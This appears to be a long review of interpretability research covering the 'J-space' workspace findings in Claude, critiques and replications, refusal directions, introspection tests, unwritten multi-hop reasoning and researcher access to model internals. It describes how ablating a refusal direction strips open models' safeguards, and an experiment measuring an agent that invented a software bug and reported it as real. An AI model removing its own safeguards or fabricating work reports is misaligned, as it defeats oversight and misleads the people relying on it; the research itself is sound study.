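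In further tests, the team studied how the model represented the middle step of 90 two-step questions. They found the direction for each middle step without using the lens, by averaging activations over many prompts that implied it, and then split it into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part typically made up only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the team held the relevant lens directions at their original values, so most of its effect had passed through those directions at later layers.

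The percentages make this result look slightly more striking than it is. The team built the lens from directions that have a strong average effect on the output, so we should expect them to have more influence than their share of the variance. But the construction does not explain why the answer changes specifically to the one that fits the new middle step.

### Suppressing the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that a small number of lens directions can reproduce, and they treat this component as the model's workspace. To find out what the workspace is for, they suppressed it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They removed the ten most active lens directions at every position over a band of layers, except any for the words the model was most likely to say next.

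Under the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, copy answers from a passage and answer multiple-choice knowledge questions about as well as before. At translating, summarizing, writing sonnets, completing analogies and working with a simple cipher, it did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5, whose workspace was intact. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could store the intermediate results in the text.

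Much of this fits a division between routine processing and flexible reasoning, but factual recall falls on both sides. Performance held up on the multiple-choice questions but not on TriviaQA's open questions. Most of the tasks where performance held up ask the model to choose or copy an answer, while many of those where it dropped ask the model to write one. Some of the damage could therefore be to the model's ability to write answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because performance also dropped on the two-step questions, which need only a one-word answer.

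A more controlled test keeps the text the same and changes only the task. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it must keep track of how many characters it has written. In one example, it broke the line at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties had no effect. When asked how long the line was, Claude answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions. The same swap changed the answer to 65. Eleven passages gave the same pattern. Along with the Spanish passage that Claude continued in Spanish after the swap to French, this is the strongest evidence that the model can use the same fact in two ways, only one of which depends on the directions the lens finds.

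### Nanda's four claims and his replication

Nanda divides the paper into four claims. He accepts the scientific claim that the model stores some intermediate results in what he calls a cognitive space, and the methodological claim that both lenses can find this space but the Jacobian lens is better at it. He is somewhat persuaded by the pragmatic claim that the lens is useful in practice, for example in auditing a model. He gives no strong opinion on the philosophical claim that the space resembles the global workspace some neuroscientists see in the brain, and calls this claim the least interesting.

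He was most persuaded by a set of results for which he could find no simpler explanation. One came from a game in which Claude had to repeat its last choice if the outcome had made it "happy" and switch if it had made it "sad". At the full stop at the end of the prompt, the lens showed words for the correct strategy, although the prompt named both. Swapping these representations between the two versions reversed Claude's choice. There would be no reason for an ordinary next-word prediction to contain a strategy at that point.

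He is more doubtful about experiments that suppress a concept and then let the model write at length. Suppressing the direction for a word may simply make the model less likely to write that word, and this alone can change the rest of the text. He would also like more data on how often the lens gives false alarms. The paper has little on this. It says that some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens.

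Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on 25 passages. Swapping a concept had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Telling Qwen to hold something in mind while it copied other text had a moderate effect on the lens readings. The results on foreign-language prompts and misspelled words replicated. Word-association scores were low, but Nanda counted them as a success because the test allowed only one correct answer and related words ranked much higher than others.

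The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be because his group made mistakes or because Qwen is weaker than Claude. The two-step questions looked promising at first, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, as a sceptic would have predicted. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and used pairs with closely related representations, such as France and Paris. His group had to write new questions for Qwen, so its results are not exactly comparable with Anthropic's.

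He describes the replication as confirming the core claims, but a more cautious summary is that the lens found meaningful concepts in another company's model and that some of them affected the model's output. The replication did not confirm the finding about unspoken steps in factual reasoning, which he had found among the most convincing results in Claude. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed attempt to replicate the work on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

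The group also found, in a result that isn't in Anthropic's paper, that four Chinese tokens appeared in the lens when Qwen read something ambiguous. Each token expresses a whole phrase, such as "what does it mean" or "this sentence". One prompt was the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the joke, but when the researchers steered against the four tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Just removing the tokens had little effect, and the group chose the prompts by hand, so Nanda calls the result preliminary. If it holds up, the lens can show what a model is about to do with a sentence as well as which concepts it contains. Other researchers could find this within weeks because the model was public.

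It is still odd that the middle layers of a model use directions related to its output words. Nanda's best guess is that later computations use these concepts in many ways, some of which involve outputting the word. He also hypothesizes that a shared direction solves a coordination problem. Many parts of the model need to write and read the concept "basketball", and any direction would work as long as they all used the same one. Some of these parts eventually help the model output "basketball", so training repeatedly nudges the shared direction towards the one for the word, while other nudges cancel out. If he is right, the logit lens works in middle layers for the same reason, and both lenses imperfectly capture shared directions that neither lens defines.

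### Hoel's objections and the charge of exaggeration

Erik Hoel's main complaint is about falsifiability, not the readouts. A heading in his essay for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, calls J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". He writes that no experiment or control in the paper addresses this problem, because it concerns the method everything else depends on. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, an article about the dispute, counts at least three criticisms in his essay, starting with the charge that J-space is unfalsifiable and trivial as a theory of consciousness.

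A commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective objected that this argument would also make it unscientific to say that water is H2O, because no experiment can separate two things that are the same. Yet the claim about water would have been false if chemists had found that H2O lacked the properties people already associated with water. Similarly, researchers could find that a supposed workspace lacks the properties people already associate with conscious thought.

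The reply works if the tests could have turned out differently, and several could have. Gurnee and colleagues chose the lens directions by their effect on words, so changing them should be expected to change what Claude reports, as they acknowledge. But the swap from Spanish to French might also have made Claude continue the passage in French, which would have been strong evidence against a separate workspace.

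Hoel's worry applies more strongly to the paper's discussion of which tasks need the workspace. The authors suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a model if the model can still do it without the J-space. Under that definition, nobody could ever discover an automatic task that depends on the J-space. The authors also admit that they cannot predict whether a given task will need it. Until they can, their claim that the workspace is selective describes the tasks they tested well but is only a weak theory about other tasks.

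Hoel also objects to how the work was presented, complaining that the difference between press releases and research is shrinking. He compares large, rapid releases to a Gish gallop, a debating tactic of making more claims than an opponent has time to answer. The paper's length does make it hard to check. But the reports that people had to rely on in July included critical ones that Anthropic itself had invited and published. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two colleagues wrote in the invited commentary that the case for a global workspace was not conclusive.

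The most enthusiastic commentators were Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They helped develop the theory that the paper applies to Claude, so they have a stake in its success. Even so, they asked for evidence that concepts enter the workspace abruptly, as their theory predicts. Anthropic then added an experiment that blended the input vectors of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later layers settled on one country or the other. The review improved the paper, although its authors chose the reviewers.

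The charge that the paper exaggerates is fair about some of its labels. The title says that the representations "form a global workspace", and *J-Space* opens by noting headlines that said Anthropic had found consciousness. The paper itself, however, takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and it lists several ways in which the model differs from a brain. The name "J-space" also misleadingly suggests a separate compartment. The J-space consists of the activations that a few lens directions, typically up to 25, can reproduce. There are more lens directions than dimensions, and all of them together can usually reproduce any activation. The choice of labels has little bearing on the experimental results, such as whether swapping France for China changes the capital to Beijing.

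### Which parts were new

The idea behind the Jacobian lens was the least new part of the work. By 2024 researchers had already read middle layers through the output vocabulary, corrected each layer with its own linear map, averaged Jacobians, and looked for words beyond the next one. Nobody seems to have combined these techniques before, and doing so was a moderate improvement in method.

Gurnee and colleagues also list close precedents for some of the findings. In essentially the same experiment as the spider one, Li and colleagues used the older logit lens to find the unspoken middle step of a two-step question, then changed the answer by patching along the direction the lens gave them. Wendler and colleagues found English concepts in the middle layers of models that were processing other languages. Anthropic's earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku covered planned rhymes and the step from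 Dallas to Texas.

The newer finding is that the same small set of directions serves all of these purposes and that routine processing can work without it. This has a partial precedent in earlier work by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the July paper. They showed that a model can store a fact about a character in two formats and answer direct questions from only one of them. The July paper extended this to languages, line lengths, arithmetic and choices, and tested it by intervention in each case. Critics are right that the unspoken steps were already known, but that objection does not apply to the Spanish and line-length results.

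The scale was new in that nobody outside Anthropic could have run these experiments on Claude. It is less clear that the experiments needed a model of that size. The authors say they don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace or none at all, and the mixed results on Qwen and GPT-2 leave both possibilities open.

The paper's application that goes furthest beyond earlier work is a new kind of training. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when interrupted mid-task and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour in the task itself. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and asked it for a progress report. The average dishonesty score, from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (presenting the invented bug as real), fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

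After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens while Haiku read the transcripts. When the researchers removed 176 directions for such words, the score rose back to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test, in which Haiku played a professional with secret instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it only to 0.23. Nanda liked the technique but did not think it gave much support to the paper's main claims, because other theories of how language models work could also have inspired it. The logit lens might have shown some of the same words, but the removal test requires directions that the model actually uses, and on that measure the Jacobian lens had the clearest advantage over the older methods.

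## Whether findings change as models grow

Gurnee's team could not tell whether models smaller than Claude have a workspace of the same kind. It is similarly unclear whether most other findings from frontier laboratories hold in smaller models. If scale adds little, a researcher with a downloaded model should see roughly what Anthropic sees in Claude, but if frontier models need separate study, the largest ones should contain things that smaller ones lack.

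### Refusal in open-weight models

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for what produces the refusal. For each open-weight model they studied, they took the average activation on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones. Scaled to a length of one, the difference gives a direction r, which they removed from an activation h by computing

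h − (h · r) r

With r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), h · r is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so subtracting 2r from h gives (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. They removed r this way at every layer and token position and gave the models 100 harmful instructions. The original models refused nearly all of them. With r removed, the models largely lost the ability to refuse, and adding r made them refuse harmless requests.

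The same method worked on one model after another, which is good evidence that a finding can carry over. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of model safety across languages, summarises two later papers, both from 2025, that complicate the original finding. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness, at the instruction, and a separate one for refusal, at the tokens just after it. Under some jailbreaks, a model complies while still representing the request as harmful.

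*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of refusals. The directions differed, and refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over a missing ability or an unclear request. Yet steering the model with any of the directions had much the same effect. The paper attributes this to a core of sparse-autoencoder features that all the groups share, while other features shape the style of each refusal.

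These corrections came from sorting refusals into finer categories and looking at more token positions. If a 2026 study of a larger model found refusal to be more complicated than the 2024 result suggested, much of the difference would come from two more years of analysis, though a reader might attribute it to the model's size.

### Circuit analysis on Chinchilla

Methods might also stop working as models grow. In 2023 most circuit studies used very small models, such as the version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied the same techniques to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many.

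"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, Chinchilla gave the letter of the right answer 68% of the time. A model from the same family with 7 billion weights scored 26%, where guessing would score 25%. The smaller model scored 32% when it was graded on the text of the answer instead of the letter, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its label.

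Every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the team could calculate how much each one contributed directly to the score for the right letter. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, which makes 5,200 components. Just 45 of them supplied 80% of the positive contribution. Patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance, so the old techniques had worked up to this point.

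Explaining those components was harder. Some heads attend to the letter beside the correct answer and copy it to the output. The team compressed what these heads compare into three dimensions without losing accuracy, and concluded that the dimensions roughly encode an item's place in a list. But when the team replaced A to D with random letters, an item's place in the list explained only part of what the heads did. This difficulty may have nothing to do with Chinchilla's size. The 7-billion-parameter model couldn't do the task, so there was no smaller circuit to compare.

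A researcher with only the smaller model, which scored 26% compared with the larger model's 68%, would have had no circuit to find. According to a footnote in the paper, the ability probably appeared only at scale because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, which gave the models few examples to learn from. Models with under 10 billion weights have since learned to answer such questions well, which fits this explanation.

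Interpretability methods are also harder to use on longer prompts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits its method finds, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Current models can write thousands of words of reasoning. A method could therefore work on a frontier model but still be too slow to analyze the long reasoning that people most want to study.

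### Features shared between languages

In the same article, Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model by recording which features were active in each for the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. If 30 features are active in both and 120 in at least one, the overlap is 25%. Haiku's overlap was more than twice the smaller model's, and the difference was especially large for languages with different alphabets.

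Shared features were more common in the larger model, but the smaller model already had them. Someone studying only the smaller model could have discovered these features, but not how common they would become. Two models are also weak evidence of a trend. Each needed its own transcoder, and a better transcoder might find more shared features even in an identical model.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the training data instead of model size, retraining models on different mixtures of English and other languages. It found shared representations even when no language dominated, but the mixture still affected how the models represented each language. Haiku's larger overlap could therefore come partly from its training data.

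### Noticing an injected concept

Noticing an injected concept is the strongest candidate for an ability that only the best models have. Lindsey (2026) tested nine public Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Anthropic had announced the work in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025).

Lindsey picked 50 random words. He made a vector for each one by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, as in the July paper's "lightning" experiment, and added the vector while it read the question and replied. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection and only then named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that had already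 written "ocean" for no reason could work out from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the public models claimed to detect one, though that result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. In one odd failure, a model injected with "ocean" replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

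The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which suggests they weren't simply pushing the model towards "yes". Claiming a detection might also have been the easiest way for the model to bring up the word. Lindsey tested this by inviting Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. It noticed random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at four times the usual strength.

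Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study and did best overall. Among the other seven, more capable models did not reliably do better. Some older models were reluctant to take part. Versions trained to avoid refusals did better, but some of those also reported injections that had not happened. None of the base models, which have had no post-training, detected injections more often than they raised false alarms. Lindsey writes that it is unclear whether the differences between the finished models come from pretraining, post-training or both.

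One result in the study of introspection varied between models, but another experiment gave the same basic result in all of them. Lindsey asked each model to write a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". All of them represented the word internally, but less strongly when he told them not to think about it.

### The same test on open-weight models

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, repeated the detection test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model. They injected the steering only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only through stored results from the earlier tokens. Its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one.

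The logit lens, however, showed a strong "yes" signal around layer 60 of 64, which weakened sharply in the last few layers. Without this check, the earlier result would have suggested that a model of this size can't do the task. The team then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The 39.9% figure is about twice Opus's rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because Lindsey's models also had to name the concept without a list to choose from.

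When Qwen did get a list of nine concepts, the logit lens at layer 62 identified "programming" almost every time, "death" 89% of the time and "truth" 86% of the time under the most favourable prompt. It never identified "cats" or "bread". Opus 4.1 was also best with abstract words, such as "justice" and "betrayal". This similarity suggests that the two models may use the same mechanism, but nobody has shown that they do.

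Some of the Qwen results are harder to explain as introspection. Injections also shifted the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, those answers shifted more than the answers to questions about introspection. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question preceded by filler text. Accuracy is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%. Injections may work partly by making the model less certain, but they do more than add noise, because random vectors of the same strength had almost no effect.

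The team also tried two larger models. With the explanatory document, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 69.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which is consistent with the ability growing with size. Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2% without the document and 37.9% with it, which is worse than guessing. Two models of almost the same size performed very differently with the same document, and a comparison using only one prompt could make either look more introspective.

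Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, conclude in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that this ability comes largely from post-training. They also list other replications on open-weight models. In one, Rivera and Africa used light fine-tuning to raise detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false positives, and the model named 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training. Macar, Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that models can do more than they show by default. But the fine-tuning might have taught the skill, in which case the result tells us little about other models of that size.

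The basic result also held in models that anyone can download. Opus stood out because it reported injections in its output with fairly little prompting. A researcher who tested only Qwen's outputs would have missed the signal.

### Reasoning steps that models don't write down

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reported that models often failed two-step, or two-hop, questions, such as who married the performer of "Imagine", when they had to answer immediately.

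In December 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimated that models still correctly answered only around 30% of questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which John Coltrane died. It also measured maths problems by how long a person would need to solve them, and estimated that the length a model can solve without writing anything down was doubling about every nine months. Tasks that a model can do in parallel are much easier. For example, models could often tell whether a large program had a bug, which would take a person 30 minutes.

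A month later Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written reasoning. Gemini has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the tester had to write the start of its reply and discard any response that contained reasoning. There is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, ahead of the newer Opus 4.5, so later models don't always do better.

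In September 2026, Rohan Subramani posted the latest figures, from an informal test of GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote 24 questions, asked each at least 20 times, and checked that OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. In one group of questions, the model must work out which inventor a city's airport is named after, then name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani added steps by describing the city less and less directly.

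| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70% and 62% is four answers out of 50 and could be chance. The difference between the two models is too large to be chance, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. He made up many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It might have skipped a step on some questions, which the output wouldn't reveal, but he thinks this is unlikely for most of them.

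This growth affects interpretability because a model that can't complete a chain of five steps internally has no such chain for researchers to study. This may partly explain why the two-step swaps gave a poor result on Qwen, since Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. Long internal chains are the best reason in this section to study frontier models in particular.

Still, the cause may not be size. Astra has a looped architecture, which sends activations through some of the same layers more than once. The model can then use a fact it retrieves late in the first pass to look up another fact in the next. Subramani suspects that looping explains much of the improvement, although he says it less than doubles the number of sequential steps. He reports that OpenAI instead credits the model's greater intelligence, which he finds unsatisfying as an explanation because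 it doesn't include a mechanism. If he is right about looping, a much smaller looped model might manage longer chains than a large conventional one.

### What changes along with size

Outsiders usually can't tell how large a frontier model is, since developers seldom publish the number of weights. "Larger" in these comparisons often means newer or more capable. Greater size might explain why Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5 on two-hop questions, but only Anthropic could check. Even a published count can mislead. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token, so it is much larger than Chinchilla by total weights but much smaller by weights used per token.

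Training data also complicates comparisons between model sizes, as the rarity of multiple-choice questions did for Chinchilla. Lindsey's introspection paper has been public since October 2025, so later models may have been trained on it. Putting its abstract in a prompt, along with an explanation of how a model stores earlier results, greatly changed Qwen's answers. A model that learned about the experiment in training might do better for the same reason, whatever its size.

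Post-training changes what a model reports and perhaps also what it represents. Dehaene and colleagues highlight the July paper's finding that the workspace already exists in the base model and that post-training adds the assistant's point of view. A laboratory's post-training is usually private, so an outsider who finds no such point of view in an open-weight model can't tell whether the model is too small or was trained differently. Training a model to reason in writing is another complication, because it might reduce the pressure to do several steps internally, or it might improve the internal steps as well.

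Very large open-weight models can help test whether a finding in Claude is due to size. If size alone produced the finding, it should also appear in some of these models, even though they tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. If it doesn't, differences in training or architecture are the likelier explanation. Claude's internals would still be just as worth studying, since the combination of data, architecture and post-training that produced the finding would exist only inside Anthropic. Much of the case for frontier research therefore doesn't depend on showing that size causes anything, but its defenders can't assume that a finding in Claude will appear in every model of the same size.

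### An experiment that would isolate size

To isolate the effect of size, a developer would train one architecture at, say, six sizes, from 1 billion weights to several hundred billion. The developer would train every model on the same text in the same order and use the same post-training. Researchers would train several copies at each size, because two runs can differ by chance. They would then run the same tests on every model, including tests of refusal, shared features, injected concepts and unwritten steps, with the same rules for choosing layers, strengths and prompts. They would need to fix those rules in advance because the best prompt for one model can work terribly for another, as the Llama result shows.

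Researchers could use a second set of models to separate the effects of size and capability. A small model trained on more text can sometimes match a larger one's accuracy at predicting the next token. If two such models detected injections equally well, capability would be the better explanation. If the larger one did better, size itself would matter. Researchers could also test each model before and after post-training to find out what post-training contributes.

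None of the studies in this section ran this experiment in full. Lieberum and colleagues compared behaviour at three sizes within one family but analysed the circuit only in the largest. The study of language mixtures ran the same kind of experiment on one of the confounds by deliberately changing the data. Anthropic's comparison of shared features used two models, and Pearson-Vogel's larger models came from two companies.

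University researchers could do a small version of this comparison. The open-weight Pythia family, which Cunningham's group used for sparse autoencoders, was designed to allow such comparisons. Its models have up to 12 billion weights and were all trained on the same text in the same order. They would be suitable for studying how features change with size, but they are probably too weak for long chains of unwritten reasoning, and they have had no assistant training. Extending the series to the size of a frontier model would cost far more than most academic groups could afford. A frontier laboratory that trains smaller models to plan its large ones may already have many of the models it would need.

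## Why usually only the developer can study a model's activations

A person who pays to use a closed model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. Some services also return a summary of the model's reasoning, or the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. The activations stay on the developer's computers.

### What the user of a closed model can measure

Token probabilities contain a little information about a model's internals, and Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, show how much. The model finishes with one vector, z. It scores each token by multiplying z entry by entry with that token's own vector, u, and adding the products. Converting the scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from each of them, so the constant disappears when a user compares two tokens:

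log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (u_yes − u_no)

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, their logarithms differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. This difference measures z along a single direction, so the user has learned one combination of the several thousand numbers in the last layer. The model computed several thousand more at each earlier layer for the same token. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls access to output probabilities "grey-box". Chlenski's team at Meta reports that the Claude and GPT-5 families don't offer even this level of access.

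Even the text can be hard to attribute to the model, because a commercial product may combine a language model with a hidden system prompt, filters, web search or a second model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that outsiders can't tell which component caused a given behaviour. The product also changes over time. When other researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, scores shifted by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions they tested, so nobody outside the company can repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison.

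### What each method needs

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classified 66 AI safety papers by the kind of model access they used. Of the 25 on interpretability, 14 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine studied models anyone could download, and two used a mixture. None relied solely on an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything". Academics wrote 18 of the 66 papers, and only one of those 18 studied a model built in-house.

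That is a slight exaggeration, because the methods in the earlier sections differ in what they need.

| Method | Reads activations | Overwrites activations | Uses gradients | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting parts of the prompt | No | No | No | Token probabilities |
| Probing | Yes | No | No | Labelled examples |
| Logit lens | Yes | No | No | The final output matrix |
| Jacobian lens | Yes | Only for swaps | Yes | The final output matrix |
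| Steering | Usually | Yes | No | |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, often for billions of tokens | Only to test features | No | |
| Attribution graph | Yes | Yes | Yes | A trained transcoder |
| Natural language autoencoder | Yes | Only to test explanations | To train the copies | Trainable copies of the model |

The method in the last row comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One network describes an activation in ordinary prose, and a second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Both networks start as copies of the model under study, though the second keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. An outsider who could record Claude's activations but not copy Claude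 could not build this version of the tool.

The Anthropic team used the method to investigate a fault in early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. The descriptions can contain false details, so it mattered that the team could check the data. The investigation required activations, copies of the model, an unfinished version of it and its training data, none of which a customer has.

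Michaelov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about research into mechanisms in general. They rate closed models as insufficient for this research and open-weight models as only sometimes sufficient, because a researcher may also need the training data or code.

### How the strongest models became closed

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, smallest version first, because it was worried about misuse. By November anyone could download the largest version, which Turner's group later used for its steering experiments. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020, and GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* notes that the company decided which applications to permit. OpenAI still published GPT-3's size and design, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it withheld the architecture, size, hardware, training data and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape" and "safety implications"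 without indicating how much each mattered.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) lists programmes that gave academics, governments and civil society access to GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B. According to commenters on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, outsiders could get access to GPT-4's base model fairly easily in 2023. They used it through an API, so they could study the text it produced but not its activations.

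Companies now often publish the weights of one model and keep those of a better one private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Meta's Llama 4 as open-weight, but Meta offered Muse Spark, from April 2026, only through an API. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. On an index by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and GPT-5 about 150.

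### The reasons for withholding internals

The clearest reason to keep weights private is theft, since anyone who copies the weights file has the model permanently. Activations should be much safer to share because they come from one prompt at a time, but Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to them could work out the weights approximately. They cite no evidence for this, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still treated the effect of different kinds of access on theft as an open question. Limiting how many activations a researcher can collect would presumably reduce the risk, but it is unclear by how much.

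Any kind of access to a model raises the concern that competitors will copy it. Even without activations, they can train a model to imitate another's text, but activations would reveal more, such as the number and size of the layers. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), describes outside access as a possible risk to trade secrets. Bucknall and Trager add that even publishing a model's size can give competitors a target.

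The risk of misuse depends on whether researchers can overwrite activations or only read them. Someone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, as the experiments on the refusal direction showed, and the developer can't take the weights back. An interface that lets people overwrite activations would let them do the same, although the developer could monitor them and revoke their access. Reading activations doesn't change what the model does. A developer worried only about misuse could therefore let many researchers read activations but allow only a few trusted ones to overwrite them.

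Privacy is a good reason to withhold activations from real use, but a weak reason to refuse an outsider who supplies the prompts, since those activations contain nothing from other customers' conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could read traits such as a user's gender or occupation from activations when the context implied them. Withholding data from real use also limits what outsiders can study. The same team compared test transcripts with real traffic to check whether Claude suspected it was being tested, which an outsider without that traffic couldn't do.

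Giving outside researchers access to activations is also a substantial engineering problem. For example, if a model has 100 layers and its residual stream has a vector of 10,000 two-byte numbers at each layer, it produces 2 million bytes of activations per token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, which is only a few kilobytes of text, produces 2 gigabytes. Commercial services also process many customers' requests together, so they would have to prevent one researcher's changes to the activations from affecting anyone else's answers.

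Few customers would pay for access to a model's activations, which are of no use to someone who wants an essay or a computer program. Bucknall and Trager expect the cost of providing this access to put developers off unless they benefit from the outside research. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* similarly says that companies currently have little incentive to make interfaces for fine-tuning (further training) safe enough for outsiders.

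Permanent loss of the model is the only concern that applies to sharing weights but not activations. The others apply to activations to some degree, but a developer could reduce most of them by controlling what researchers request and what leaves its servers.

### Tools for open-weight models

Outsiders mostly study models they can download. They often don't need to train interpretability tools themselves, which would mean recording activations for millions or billions of tokens. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, for example, is a public set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. A researcher can download an autoencoder, run Gemma 2 on a sentence and see which features become active.

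Neuronpedia offers many such tools in a web browser. In 2026 it added natural language autoencoders in May, a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads across 37 models in June, and the Jacobian lens in July (Neuronpedia, 2026). Several of these releases came from work with Anthropic, which usually publishes its code and ready-made tools for open-weight models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey did this for their improved lens, with an interactive demonstration on Qwen. For natural language autoencoders, Anthropic released the training code and several trained examples for open models, but not the autoencoders for Opus 4.6.

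These releases let outsiders check and improve a method, and sometimes outsiders develop one independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with developing a closely related pair of networks at the same time. They list frontier scale as one of the ways their work differs from Chalnev's.

### Shared machines

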